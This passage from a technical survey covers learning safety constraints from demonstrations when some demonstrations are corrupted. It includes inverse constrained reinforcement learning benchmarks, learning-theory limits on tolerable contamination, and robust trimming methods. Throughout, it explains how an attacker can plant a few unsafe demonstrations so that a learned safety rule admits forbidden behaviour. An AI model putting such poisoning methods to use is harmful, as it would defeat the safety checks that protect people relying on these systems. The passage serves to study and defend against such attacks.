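In the earlier example, 100 demonstrators took a detour worth 9 points and one took a shortcut worth 10. That single shortcut ruled out the hard constraint. With a graded φ, the balance is

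φ = e^(−Δ) · η/(1−η), or 1 if that is smaller,

where Δ is the number of points by which the unsafe route beats the safe one. Here φ comes to about 0.0037, so the shortcut stays almost entirely forbidden.

This protection depends on how much reward the unsafe behavior earns. Suppose the bad demonstrator instead did something unsafe that earned only 4 points. Even without a constraint, the model's policy would do this about 0.7% of the time, less often than the demonstrators' 1%, so φ rises to 1. An attacker could therefore get an unsafe behavior accepted by demonstrating it in a task where it earns little reward, then waiting for someone to reuse the constraint in a task where it earns more.

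The practical algorithm settles at a different value of φ, because its policy doesn't follow the model's formula exactly. Anwar and colleagues train the policy to keep the average of 1 − φ(τ) below a small threshold ξ. If the detour has φ = 1, the policy can take the shortcut with probability ξ/(1−φ). Setting this equal to η, the fraction of bad demonstrations, gives φ = 1 − ξ/η for the shortcut whenever η is larger than ξ. With ξ at 0.001 and one bad demonstration in 101, φ is about 0.90. The policy still takes the shortcut only about 1% of the time, but a yes-or-no constraint with a cutoff of 0.5 on φ would classify the shortcut as safe.

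The downward push on φ is also irregular. If the policy takes the shortcut in 1% of trajectories, a batch of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no shortcut, and then nothing offsets the rise in φ. To save computation, Anwar and colleagues reuse older trajectories, reweighted by the ratio of the new φ to the old one. Reweighting can't help if none of those trajectories contains the shortcut. However, they stop updating φ when the estimated gap between the old policy and the new one becomes too large, which limits the drift.

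### A conflict that protects the learner

When all the demonstrations are safe, the push against demonstrated behavior is unhelpful. As the policy improves, it visits the same states as the demonstrators, and the updates for those states conflict. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) reports that this slows training and can make the learner label safe demonstrated states as unsafe. But the same conflict lets the learner overrule a bad demonstration, so a method that removes the conflict may also remove this protection.

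Peng and Billard's remedy, positive-unlabeled constraint learning, treats every demonstrated state as certainly safe and every state the policy visits as unlabeled. It marks an unlabeled state as reliably unsafe if its distance to the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. A classifier then learns φ from the demonstrated and reliably unsafe states. In a test of learning a robot arm's speed limits from 30 safe demonstrations, the learned policy broke the limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the maximum-entropy method.

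One bad trajectory would harm this method more. In the obstacle experiments, the distance is to the single nearest demonstrated state, so nothing within the threshold distance of any state on a bad trajectory can be marked reliably unsafe in this way. Averaging over three neighbors would help little, because a trajectory contains many states close together. A reward filter can make the problem worse, because it keeps a policy trajectory only if it earns enough reward compared with the demonstration that started in the same place. If that demonstration took the forbidden shortcut, its reward is high, and the filter may discard the trajectories that would have shown that the shortcut is unsafe.

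*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reduces the conflict more selectively. Its method estimates how common each kind of behavior is among the demonstrations and gives less weight to policy trajectories that resemble the common kinds. Trajectories with a rare violation would probably keep their weight, so training would still push the constraint to penalize the violation.

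They also learn a soft constraint, which they say can allow for violations in expert data. Their learner raises the cost of the policy's trajectories while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and a violating trajectory can cost at most 1, up to 5% of the demonstrations can be violations before the learner has to lower the cost of violating. But a policy trained with the learned constraint may also violate it in 5% of its trajectories.

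### Four ways to learn φ

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the later survey, compares four learners. One is Maximum Entropy Constraint Learning (MECL), the method of Anwar and colleagues.

Binary Classifier Constraint Learning (BC2L) trains a classifier φ to distinguish expert trajectories from the policy's. With equal amounts of both, an ideal classifier outputs d(x)/(d(x) + p(x)), where d is the density of the expert data and p is the density of the policy data. If a region contains 1% of the expert data and 0.1% of the policy data, φ is about 0.91 there, however dangerous the region is. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, φ is one half everywhere they go, so it no longer distinguishes the shortcut from the detour.

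Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) uses a similar classifier but adds log φ to the reward instead of using a separate constraint. If the detour has φ = 1, a shortcut that earns one extra point is worse than the detour only when the shortcut's φ is below 0.37. If a bad demonstration raises φ above that value, the shortcut earns more total reward than the detour, even though it breaks the rule.

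A transfer experiment by Anwar and colleagues fits this account of the two classifiers. They learned a constraint with a simulated four-legged robot, then applied it to a different robot and to a copy of the original with two disabled legs. With constraints from the classifier or the adversarial method, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint. Only the maximum-entropy constraint let the new robots perform as well as an expert.

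Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL) learns a probability distribution for each value of φ. Its policy must satisfy every constraint sampled from these distributions, which makes it cautious where few demonstrations leave the constraint uncertain. However, the underlying likelihood still assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraint.

### The benchmark with violating demonstrations

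Liu and colleagues tested all four methods on simulated robots that must not move past a given position. The rewards tempt them to do so. In three of the tasks, for example, moving backward is easier than moving forward, and the forbidden region lies behind the robot. With clean demonstrations, these percentages of test runs contained a violation:

| Environment | Allowed position | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
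|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | −3 or above | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Blocked Ant | −3 or above | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | −0.015 or above | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Blocked Walker | −3 or above | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0.5 or below | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |

A robot can have a low violation rate because it hardly moves. GACL's walker never violated the constraint, but it scored 28 points, compared with 127 for MECL's walker.

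Liu and colleagues produced bad data by making the expert take random actions during recording, so that some trajectories entered the forbidden region. They built datasets with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories. As the share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint much more often and earned less reward before their first violation. BC2L and GACL degraded most. MECL was the most robust, though its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

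MECL's advantage partly reflects its high violation rate on clean data. That rate averaged 44% over the five environments, the highest of the four methods, while GACL's averaged 28%. On the half-cheetah, the clean-data rates were 40% for MECL and 0% for GACL, so GACL had more room to get worse. Under the balance derived above, a policy would violate about as often as its demonstrators. When 20% of demonstrations break the rules, the predicted rate is below MECL's rate on clean half-cheetah data, so the effect could be hard to see. The results are compatible with the derivation but don't confirm it. Liu and colleagues published them as training curves, without a table of final rates.

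The experiment provides little evidence about poisoning, because the violations were random rather than chosen by an attacker. The lowest share of bad demonstrations tested was 20%, far above the 1% or 0.1% that matters for an attack. Random actions also make the expert clumsy as well as unsafe, and the experiment had no comparison group of equally clumsy but safe demonstrations to show how much of the damage came from the violations themselves. The shares count whole trajectories, so they don't show how many forbidden steps each one contained.

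### Later tests on clean data

Liu and colleagues named robustness to constraint-violating experts as a challenge for future work, but later evaluations have mostly used demonstrations without violations. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a trajectory to the expert data only if it violates no constraints. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations, all free of violations, for each of four simulated tasks.

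Even so, the learners were often unsafe. In one navigation task, VICRL and the better-tuned version of Anwar and colleagues' method both incurred a safety cost of about 63 per episode, while agents trained with no constraint incurred between 49 and 61. However, in a task where the only danger was crossing a boundary, VICRL cut the cost from several hundred to about 5.

Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute part of the problem to the product in φ(τ). A single doubtful step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe, which encourages excessive caution. Long trajectories can also score low when every step looks safe, since a thousand steps with φ = 0.999 each give a product of only 0.37. They also note that a large enough reward can outweigh the doubt, so the policy may still head for risky places where φ is around 0.5.

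The earlier method that Zhang and colleagues improved on also did poorly with clean expert data, averaging 82 to 170 violating steps per 1,000 on their five robot tasks.

With error rates this high on clean data, the effect of a small contamination rate is hard to measure. If a learner already violates the constraint in 40% of test runs, and 1% contamination raises that to 41%, an experiment would need about 38,000 test runs with each dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Variation between training runs would increase the number needed.

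## Error rates that no learner can tolerate

Small contamination rates are hard to study by experiment, but some mathematical limits hold for every learner, however much data and computing time it has. These limits arise when two different safety rules, each with its own corruption, produce the same dataset.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 recordings show cars at 90 km/h and ten show cars at 130. It may be that 130 is safe on this road and 1% of drivers go that fast, or that the true limit is 100 and an attacker planted all ten. The recordings are identical in both cases, so even a million more in the same proportions would not show which is true. The learner therefore risks accepting planted behavior if it permits 130, and excluding 1% of honest driving if it doesn't.

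### With safe and unsafe examples

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned this ambiguity into limits on η. Their learner must work for any distribution of behavior. With probability at least 1−δ, its learned safe set must exclude less than a share α of the safe behavior that occurs and admit less than a share α of the unsafe behavior that occurs. The errors are malicious, so an adversary fills a random fraction η of the data with anything it likes. If the learner receives both examples labeled safe and examples labeled unsafe, it can succeed only if

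η < α/(1+α).

For α = 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof for a learner that receives a single stream of labeled examples and must misjudge less than a share α of all behavior. Suppose 90% of merges are ordinary and 10% are close. Under rule A both kinds are safe, and under rule B close merges are unsafe. The adversary controls 100 of 1,100 examples and makes them all mislabeled close merges. The other 1,000 are 900 ordinary merges and 100 close ones, all labeled correctly. Whichever rule is true, the learner sees 900 ordinary merges labeled safe and 200 close merges, half labeled safe and half unsafe. If it picks A 95% of the time when A is true, it also picks A 95% of the time when B is true, and then it misjudges the close merges, which are 10% of behavior.

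In what Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions, the adversary chooses its errors so that the data has the same distribution whichever candidate rule is correct. If it controls more examples than it needs, it can leave the extra ones uncorrupted.

This limit is essentially the best possible. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) notes that a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples reaches an error of about η/(1−η), which is the same limit solved for α. Blanc also shows that a learner can halve this error by answering with probabilities, for example by permitting close merges half the time. This improves average accuracy, but a car that may merge dangerously half the time is still not safe.

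Learning just below the limit takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples when η is Δ below the limit. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of behaviors that the rules in a class can sort into safe and unsafe in every possible way. With α = 10% and d = 11, and ignoring constant factors, a gap of one percentage point requires about 2,100 examples and a gap of 0.1 percentage points requires about 111,000.

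An adversary who can choose which examples to overwrite needs only about half as many. In a clean sample of 1,000 merges, 100 of them close, it can relabel 50 of the close ones, leaving them evenly split between the two labels. Blanc gives 2η as the best error for definite answers in this case, so the limit on η is about 5% when α = 10%.

### With safe examples only

Many constraint learners receive only examples labeled safe, and for them the limits can be much lower. Kearns and Li call a class of sets positive t-splittable if it contains t sets c₁, …, cₜ, and there are behaviors u₁, …, uₜ and v, such that

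- every one of the t sets contains v, and
- each set cⱼ contains all of u₁, …, uₜ except uⱼ.

In other words, all the candidates permit v, and each forbids a different one of the other t behaviors. If the class is positive t-splittable and δ ≤ 1/t, a learner with only safe examples can succeed only if

η < α/(t−1).

A safety rule can take the form of a checklist of n possible prohibitions, such as those against tailgating or merging without a signal, with only some in force. A behavior is safe if it breaks none of the prohibitions in force. Such a rule is called a conjunction. Let uⱼ be a behavior that breaks only prohibition j, let v be one that breaks none, and let cⱼ be the rule with only prohibition j in force. These choices satisfy the definition with t = n. With eleven possible prohibitions and α = 10%, the limit is 1% when the learner has only safe examples, compared with 9.1% when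 it also has unsafe ones.

To see why, suppose only prohibition 11 is in force. Of 1,010 demonstrations, 1,000 are honest. The driver breaks nothing on the list in 900 of these, and in the other 100 breaks one of the ten prohibitions that are not in force, with ten demonstrations for each. The adversary adds ten demonstrations that break prohibition 11. The learner now sees 900 demonstrations with no violations and eleven groups of ten, each breaking a different prohibition. If prohibition 4 were the one in force, the adversary could have produced the same dataset by adding ten demonstrations that break it. Here η is 10/1,010, or 0.99%.

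A learner that forbids all eleven behaviors excludes 100 of the 1,000 honest demonstrations, or 10%, and the theorem requires less than 10%. To succeed, it must therefore permit at least one of the ten safe groups, although the data don't identify the planted group. It succeeds with probability at least 1−δ, so it must permit some behavior uₖ with probability at least (1−δ)/(t−1). When δ ≤ 1/t, this is at least 1/t, which here is 1/11. Now suppose that prohibition k is in force instead and that all the unsafe behavior that occurs is uₖ. The data are the same, so the learner still permits uₖ with probability at least 1/11, and whenever it does, it admits all of the unsafe behavior.

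The condition on δ matters because a learner can usually succeed in this construction by guessing. Kearns and Li point out that it could permit one of the eleven behaviors at random and forbid the rest. It would permit the planted behavior only one time in eleven, and otherwise would exclude 9% of honest driving, which is within the tolerance. The limit therefore applies only to designers who want a failure rate of at most one in eleven, which presumably includes anyone building a safety system.

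Kearns and Li use one tolerance for both errors, but in this proof α limits only contraction. The learner that fails admits all the unsafe behavior, so allowing it to admit up to 99% would not help. Allowing it to exclude 20% of safe behavior instead of 10% would double the limit to 2%. A learner that refuses every suspicious group loses t−1 honest examples for each planted one.

The limit holds even if the learner knows that exactly one prohibition is in force. It also has the right order of magnitude for conjunctions, because an algorithm by Valiant, covered in the next section, tolerates an error rate proportional to α/n.

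### A single straight boundary

The same theorem gives stricter limits for the convex sets that CoCoRL learns. The figures here are a new calculation from Kearns and Li's theorem, because they did not consider convex sets. If t behaviors are equally spaced around a circle in the plane, with v at the center, a straight line can cut off any one of them and leave the center and the others on the same side. Half-planes (the sets on one side of a straight line) and convex sets in general are therefore positive t-splittable for every t.

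With α = 10%, t = 20 and δ = 4%, the limit is 0.1/19, or about 0.53%. Raising t to 25, the largest value this δ allows, lowers the limit to 0.42%. With δ = 1%, t can be 100 and the limit is 0.10%. At the largest allowed t, the limit is roughly α times δ, so a learner that must be more reliable can tolerate less contamination. Knowing that there is only one linear constraint does not raise the limit if its direction is unknown.

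*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites a 1987 result by Natarajan that, even with clean data, no learner can learn half-planes from positive examples alone if it must handle every distribution. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives the general condition for learning from positive examples, which is that the VC dimension of all intersections of k sets in the class must stay bounded as k grows. Half-planes fail this condition because intersecting more of them produces polygons with more sides, and the VC dimension grows without limit.

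If only the 20 behaviors on the circle and the one at the center ever occur, a learner given enough clean demonstrations will see every safe one, and the closure algorithm will get the rule right. But no amount of data is enough when the contamination rate is 0.53%.

The limit on the error rate is higher for simpler classes of constraints. For example, upper and lower bounds on two features define a box, and at most four behaviors can be arranged so that, for each one, some box excludes it and contains the others. With t = 4 and α = 10%, the limit is 3.3%.

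### Why random mistakes are enough

The limits on learning from safe examples hold even without an attacker. Kearns and Li show that the same bound, α/(t−1), applies when errors are random mislabelings. In their proof, all the unsafe behavior that occurs is of one kind, so an annotator who approves unsafe demonstrations at random supplies the same examples the adversary would have planted. The annotator's collection in the first section is about 0.6% unsafe, which is above the 0.42% limit for a half-plane.

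With both kinds of label, a learner can tolerate far more random noise. Suppose a rule misjudges a share e of behavior, and chance flips each label with probability η. Diochnos gives the rule's expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels as

η + (1−2η)e.

If η is 40%, the true rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule with a 10% error disagrees with 42%. The true rule still has the fewest disagreements, so a large enough sample will reveal it or one close to it. For a finite class of N rules, it is enough to have

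2 ln(2N/δ) / (α²(1−2η)²)

examples. With eleven possible prohibitions there are 2,048 rules. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 2,260 examples without noise and 56,600 with 40% noise. At 50%, every label is a coin toss and learning is impossible.

A learner with only safe examples can't follow the majority label because it has no unsafe labels to count. If annotators call tailgating unsafe 60% of the time, a learner with every label can classify it as unsafe. A dataset of only the examples labeled safe includes the other 40% but has no record of the 60%.

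Letting an adversary choose the labels at the randomly selected positions doesn't make the noise worse. Diochnos explains that whenever the adversary leaves a label correct, the true rule gains at least as much as any bad rule. An adversary who can choose the positions is much more powerful. In one of Diochnos's examples, an attacker who can alter slightly more than α/2 of the labels forces a learner that minimizes disagreements to exceed its error tolerance.

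The table gives the limits for α = 10% when the learner must give a definite answer for each behavior.

| Labels the learner receives | What the corruption can do | Learning can fail from about |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe | Flip labels at random | 50% |
| Safe and unsafe | Choose the labels at random positions | 50% |
| Safe and unsafe | Choose behaviors and labels at random positions | 9.1% |
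| Safe and unsafe | Overwrite any examples the adversary picks | 5% |
| Safe only, eleven possible prohibitions | Mislabel at random or maliciously | 1% |
| Safe only, half-planes, δ = 4% | Mislabel at random or maliciously | 0.42% |

### Worst cases and real data

Under these theorems, a learner fails on some distribution, which may not resemble real driving. In the proofs, 90% of safe behavior is identical and all unsafe behavior is of one kind. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) stresses that α/(1+α) is the limit only when the distribution is unrestricted. As its title indicates, learners can tolerate a constant rate under suitable conditions. For learning from positive examples alone, *On the Limits of Language Generation* lists several methods that succeed when the examples follow a Gaussian or otherwise smooth distribution. However, an attacker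 who chooses the targets doesn't always need an unusual distribution. Diochnos's example with a budget of α/2 uses the uniform distribution.

Real safety data may resemble the worst case in containing many kinds of rare but legitimate behavior. A rough check suggested by the proof is to add up the shares of all the distinct kinds of behavior that each make up at most η of the data. Any one of them could be entirely planted, so a learner would have to discard them all to be sure of excluding the planted one. If a driving dataset contains forty unusual maneuvers at 0.5% each, and η could be 0.5% or more, the learner would have to discard 20% of the data.

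The theorems also measure error on the distribution that produced the data. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the reasoning with an animal whose knowledge of which plants are good to eat in the savannah may be useless in a rain forest. But a planner may choose the same unsafe behavior every time, as in the triangle example, so staying below the limit for α = 10% gives little assurance of safety. If designers want an error of at most 0.1%, the limit for malicious errors falls to about 0.1%, even when the learner has unsafe examples.

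### Corrupted records of sequential decisions

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner works out a policy from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The goal is high reward rather than a safe set, but the same ambiguity limits the learner. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary replace a fraction η of the records. They prove that no learner can guarantee a reward gap from the best policy smaller than the order of dHη, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features, which in the simplest case is the number of state-action pairs.

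The adversary concentrates on the pair with the fewest records. With 50 pairs, at least one has no more than 2% of the data, so an adversary with η = 1% can alter at least half of that pair's records. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can raise the pair's average reward by 0.5. The learner can't tell whether the action is that good or the adversary made it look that good. With 100 pairs, the adversary can control every record of the rarest one. The result holds even if the learner decides in advance how to collect the data and the adversary changes only rewards.

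In many other robust estimation problems, the error caused by contamination doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say the difference arises because the learner must solve many estimation problems from one pool of data, while the adversary can use its whole corruption budget on one of them. The limit for eleven prohibitions is low for a similar reason.

They also show that a learner may need to know how much corruption to expect. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are of action A, all with reward 1, and the other 990 are of action B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better. But A's true reward may be 0, and an adversary with η = 1% may have changed all ten records. Any learner that does well on clean data must choose A, so it loses 0.5 in the second case. Trying A a few more times would show which case is true, but that isn't possible with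 a fixed dataset, and trying an action such as tailgating could be dangerous. Random label noise is easier to handle because a learner that has both kinds of label can estimate η from how often the best rule disagrees with the labels.

Other work shows how the limits depend on the setting:

- Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure corruption by its total size ζ over n episodes, so many small changes count as much as a few large ones. For linear models, their method's error from corruption is of order ζd/n, which matches the known lower bound.
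- Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features matter and let the adversary corrupt whole trajectories. When the data cover only one good policy, their error bound grows with √(sη), compared with √(dη) in earlier work. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that makes it ten times smaller, other things equal.
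- Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, consider rewards that are occasionally very large, and prove that an error of order √η in the estimated value of actions is unavoidable. A reward of 10 that occurs 1% of the time shows why. It adds 0.1 to the average and has a variance of only about 1, so a learner can't distinguish honest rewards of this kind from planted ones.

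Noise in an expert's own actions is less harmful because more data can overcome it. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that to come within r of the expert's reward, an imitator needs a number of trajectories at least proportional to ηH/((1−η)²r²), where η is the noise rate and H is the length of the task. This number rises with both but stays finite for any noise rate below 100%.

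Zhang, Chen and colleagues left open whether imitation learning can avoid an error that grows with d. Constraint learning from safe demonstrations is similar to imitation learning because neither needs records of rewards. For constraint learners that must handle any distribution, Kearns and Li's bound of α/(t−1) already shows that the tolerable contamination rate can shrink as the number of possible prohibitions grows.

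## Trimming the learned safe set

Counting how many demonstrations break each prohibition comes close to the limit for conjunctions, the checklists of prohibitions in the previous section. The ordinary learner starts with every prohibition on the list and drops any that a demonstration breaks, so one planted demonstration can remove a prohibition. In 1985 Leslie Valiant proposed dropping a prohibition only if the share of demonstrations that break it exceeds a threshold.

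This version tolerates an error rate proportional to α/n, where n is the number of possible prohibitions. For a closely related class, Kearns and Li show that a threshold of α/(4n) is enough when the error rate η is at most α/(8n). With eleven prohibitions and α = 10%, the threshold is about 0.23% and the maximum error rate is about 0.11%. At that error rate, an attacker would control about 23 of 20,000 demonstrations but would need 46 to drop a prohibition.

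Almost all of this rule's errors are contractions, which exclude safe behavior. Only bad demonstrations break a prohibition that is in force, so with enough data the count of demonstrations that break it stays below the threshold, and the learner admits no unsafe behavior. The learner may wrongly keep up to ten prohibitions, but fewer than 0.23% of demonstrations break each one, so together they exclude at most about 2.3% of safe behavior. A planted demonstration that breaks all eleven prohibitions raises every count, but only by one.

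The tolerated rate of 0.11% is well below the 1% limit because the constants allow for random variation in the sample. With unlimited data, a learner that knew η could set the threshold just above it and tolerate any rate below 0.99%, the rate at which the earlier example with eleven groups becomes unsolvable.

### A closure algorithm that survives wrong labels

Auer and Cesa-Bianchi extended this kind of tolerance to every class of sets that is closed under intersection. In *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm* (1994), the learner sees one behavior at a time, predicts whether it is safe, and then sees a label. An adversary has corrupted some of the labels. Their version of the closure algorithm makes at most

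m + (d+1)K

mistakes. Here K is the number of corrupted labels, m is the most mistakes that the ordinary closure algorithm can make on clean data, and d measures the complexity of the class.

The factor d+1 can come from the number of examples the learner discards when labels conflict. If the class has VC dimension d, at most d of the examples are needed to determine the smallest set that contains them all. If a behavior inside this set is labeled "unsafe", either that label is wrong or at least one of the examples that determine the set was never safe. The learner can't tell which, so it discards the new example and those that determine the set, at most d+1 in total. Each time, it removes at least one corrupted label, so with K corrupted labels this can happen at most K times.

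Suppose the constraints are upper limits on closeness and speed, each with 100 possible values. On clean data, the first safe example creates a box, and each later mistake raises at least one limit, so m is 1 + 99 + 99 = 199. Two examples determine the box, so d is 2, and ten wrong labels add at most 30 mistakes.

The argument needs examples labeled unsafe, because only they can contradict the learned set. A learner that receives only safe demonstrations never purges. The bound is also vacuous for convex sets in general, whose VC dimension is infinite. It is useful for classes closed under intersection. *Learning nested differences in the presence of malicious noise* (Auer, 1997) lists several, such as boxes, conjunctions and linear subspaces. The paper also covers rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, built from such sets. The noise rate that its algorithm tolerates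 depends only on the VC dimension of the basic sets, however many layers of exceptions there are.

When a car company labels new recordings with its current model, the model's errors become training labels, which is another kind of corruption. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) proves that a closure-based learner makes the fewest possible mistakes in this setting, while some classical algorithms are easily misled.

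### Halfspace depth

Convex sets require another way of counting support. The halfspace depth of a behavior z is the smallest number of demonstrations in any closed halfspace that contains z. In two dimensions, we can find the depth by rotating a line through z until one side, including the line, holds as few demonstrations as possible. The region of depth k contains all behaviors with depth at least k. As Rousseeuw and Hubert (2018) explain in *Computation of Robust Statistics*, this region is the intersection of all halfspaces that hold at least n−k+1 of the n demonstrations. The region of depth 1 is the convex hull, and each deeper region lies inside the one before.

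A learner that permits only the region of depth k, rather than the whole hull as CoCoRL does, admits nothing unsafe as long as fewer than k demonstrations violate any one constraint. Suppose z violates constraint j. The behaviors that violate j at least as much as z does form a halfspace that contains z. Fewer than k demonstrations violate j, so this halfspace contains fewer than k demonstrations. The depth of z is therefore below k, and the learner rejects it.

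An attacker can get z accepted with k copies of it, because every halfspace that contains z then contains all k copies. The breakdown point for expansion is therefore k/n, compared with 1/n for the hull. Milder violations don't help get z accepted, because the only demonstrations that count are those that violate the constraint at least as badly as z does.

In the triangle example, each corner has ten honest demonstrations, and the reckless drive is at (1, 1). Any halfspace that contains a point of the triangle also contains a corner, so every point of the triangle has depth at least 10. Every other point of the square has depth 1, because a line parallel to the triangle's long side can separate it and the reckless drive from all the honest demonstrations. The region of depth at least 2 is therefore exactly the true triangle.

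With nine copies of the reckless drive, the region of depth 10 is still the triangle. With ten copies, (1, 1) has as much support as each honest corner, and the region of depth 10 is the whole square. Raising the depth to 11 removes (1, 1) but also removes the three honest corners. If the other 60 demonstrations all lie at the triangle's center, only the line segment from (1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2) remains at depth 11.

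The number of honest demonstrations at the rarest safe extreme therefore determines how many bad ones a learner can trim without losing safe behavior. If that number is s and the learner trims at depth k, an attacker needs k bad demonstrations to expand the safe set, or must replace s−k+1 honest ones to remove the extreme. The two counts add up to s+1 for any k. With s = 10, trimming at depth 10 lets an attacker remove the extreme by replacing a single honest demonstration, while at depth 5 expanding the set takes five replacements and removing the extreme takes six. Collecting more data of the same quality increases honest and bad support in proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger.

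### How deep to trim

Real demonstrations rarely cluster exactly at the corners, so trimming at any depth above 1 removes some safe behavior. If a large number of honest demonstrations are spread evenly over the triangle, trimming at a depth of 1% of the data removes about 8% of the triangle, and trimming at 10% removes about 49%. Trimming cuts deepest at the corners. At the 1% level, a planner rewarded only for speed loses 10% of the reward it could have earned, while one rewarded equally for speed and closeness loses only 0.5%.

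Trimming one step too shallow can make the planner do much worse. With nine bad copies at (1, 1) and a depth of 9, the learned set is again the whole square, and the second of these planners goes straight to (1, 1). A designer who is unsure of the contamination rate should normally trim too much, because that usually reduces performance rather than safety. An exception is a rare protective maneuver, such as an emergency stop, because trimming it away may leave the car with no safe option.

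An estimate of the contamination rate gives a starting point for k. The annotator in the first section produces a collection that is about 0.6% unsafe, or six demonstrations in 1,000 on average. Because the number varies, k must be at least 13 to keep the chance of k or more bad demonstrations below 1%. This assumes that all the bad demonstrations could violate the same constraint, as an attacker would arrange. If they are accidents that fall evenly across ten constraints, and each accident violates only one, a k of 5 is enough.

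Without such an estimate, engineers can plot the size of the region against the depth. In the triangle with nine bad copies, the area stays at 1 up to depth 9 and then falls to 0.5. The sudden drop shows that half of the learned set depends on a few demonstrations, which engineers can then inspect. The plot would look the same if the nine drives were legitimate but rare, so engineers still have to inspect them.

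Trimming also makes the target easier to estimate. Ilienko, Molchanov and Turin (2023), in *Strong limit theorems for empirical halfspace depth trimmed regions*, study demonstrations spread evenly over a convex set. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the trimmed region approaches its limit at the rate √(log log n / n) in any number of dimensions. In d dimensions, the convex hull of the demonstrations approaches a set with a smoothly curved boundary at the rate (log n / n)^(2/(d+1)). With ten features, and ignoring constant factors, going from a thousand demonstrations to a million divides the trimmed region's error by about 27 and the hull's by only about 3. However, the trimmed region converges to a set smaller than the true safe set.

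### Why a center is easier to protect

Statisticians originally used depth to find the middle of a dataset. The halfspace median is the deepest point, or the center of the deepest region if several points tie. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, prove that its breakdown point is at least 1/(d+1) in d dimensions and can reach 1/3 if the data are symmetric. Methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points no higher than 1/(d+1).

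The figure of 1/3 comes from comparing depths. If an attacker puts a share η of the data at one distant point, that point has a depth of η, because a line can separate it from all the honest data. If the honest data are symmetric, any line through their center has half of them on each side, so the center has a depth of at least (1−η)/2. The distant point can be as deep as the center only if η is at least 1/3.

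Convex-hull peeling does worse. It removes every point on the hull, then every point on the hull of what remains, and so on. An attacker can line up the bad points behind one another so that each round removes only one. A hull in d dimensions has at least d+1 corners, so peeling then removes at least d honest points for each bad one. In the triangle example, the first round removes the reckless drive and all thirty honest corner demonstrations, whereas the region of depth 2 keeps those thirty.

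Chen and Tyler (2002), in *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median*, calculate that for data from a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, 1% contamination can move the halfspace median by at most 0.025 standard deviations, and 10% by at most 0.28. The center moves this little because many uncontaminated points lie on every side of it. A boundary has few or none beyond it, so there is little to offset a small number of bad points there.

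A learner can estimate the center and spread from the bulk of the data and place the boundary a fixed number of spreads from the center. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a measure of outlyingness that, in every direction, divides a point's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of all the data points' distances from that median. The nine drivers in the first section have a median speed of 90 km/h and a MAD of 4. A learner that permits anything within 2.5 MADs allows speeds from 80 to 100, and it allows the same range after the misplaced decimal point turns 97 into 970. The method's weakness is that the factor of 2.5 can't be determined from the safe demonstrations. A factor of 3 would permit 102, which is above the true limit of 100.

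A point's distance from the center also doesn't show whether it is genuine. *Data depth and floating body* (2018) shows a cluster of stars in which four giants pull the mean and the estimated spread toward themselves, while the halfspace median stays with the main group. But the giants are real stars, so a learner that trimmed them would get the range of possible stars wrong.

### Smallest sets and one-class classifiers

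A minimum-volume set is the smallest set in a chosen class that contains a required share of the data. In the original triangle example, the smallest convex set that contains 99 of the 100 demonstrations is the triangle, because leaving out the reckless drive halves the area and leaving out any other demonstration doesn't change it.

When there are ten reckless copies and this method can leave out ten demonstrations, it can still recover the triangle, even though depth can't distinguish (1, 1) from an honest corner. It leaves out (1, 1) because that reduces the area most. It would make the same choice if driving both close and fast were safe and ten honest drivers had done it, so it relies on a preference for small sets and has no more evidence than the depth method. An attacker can also exploit this preference when the class allows scattered sets. On a grid, the smallest set with 95% of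 the demonstrations consists of the fullest cells, so enough copies in one forbidden cell will get that cell accepted while adding very little volume.

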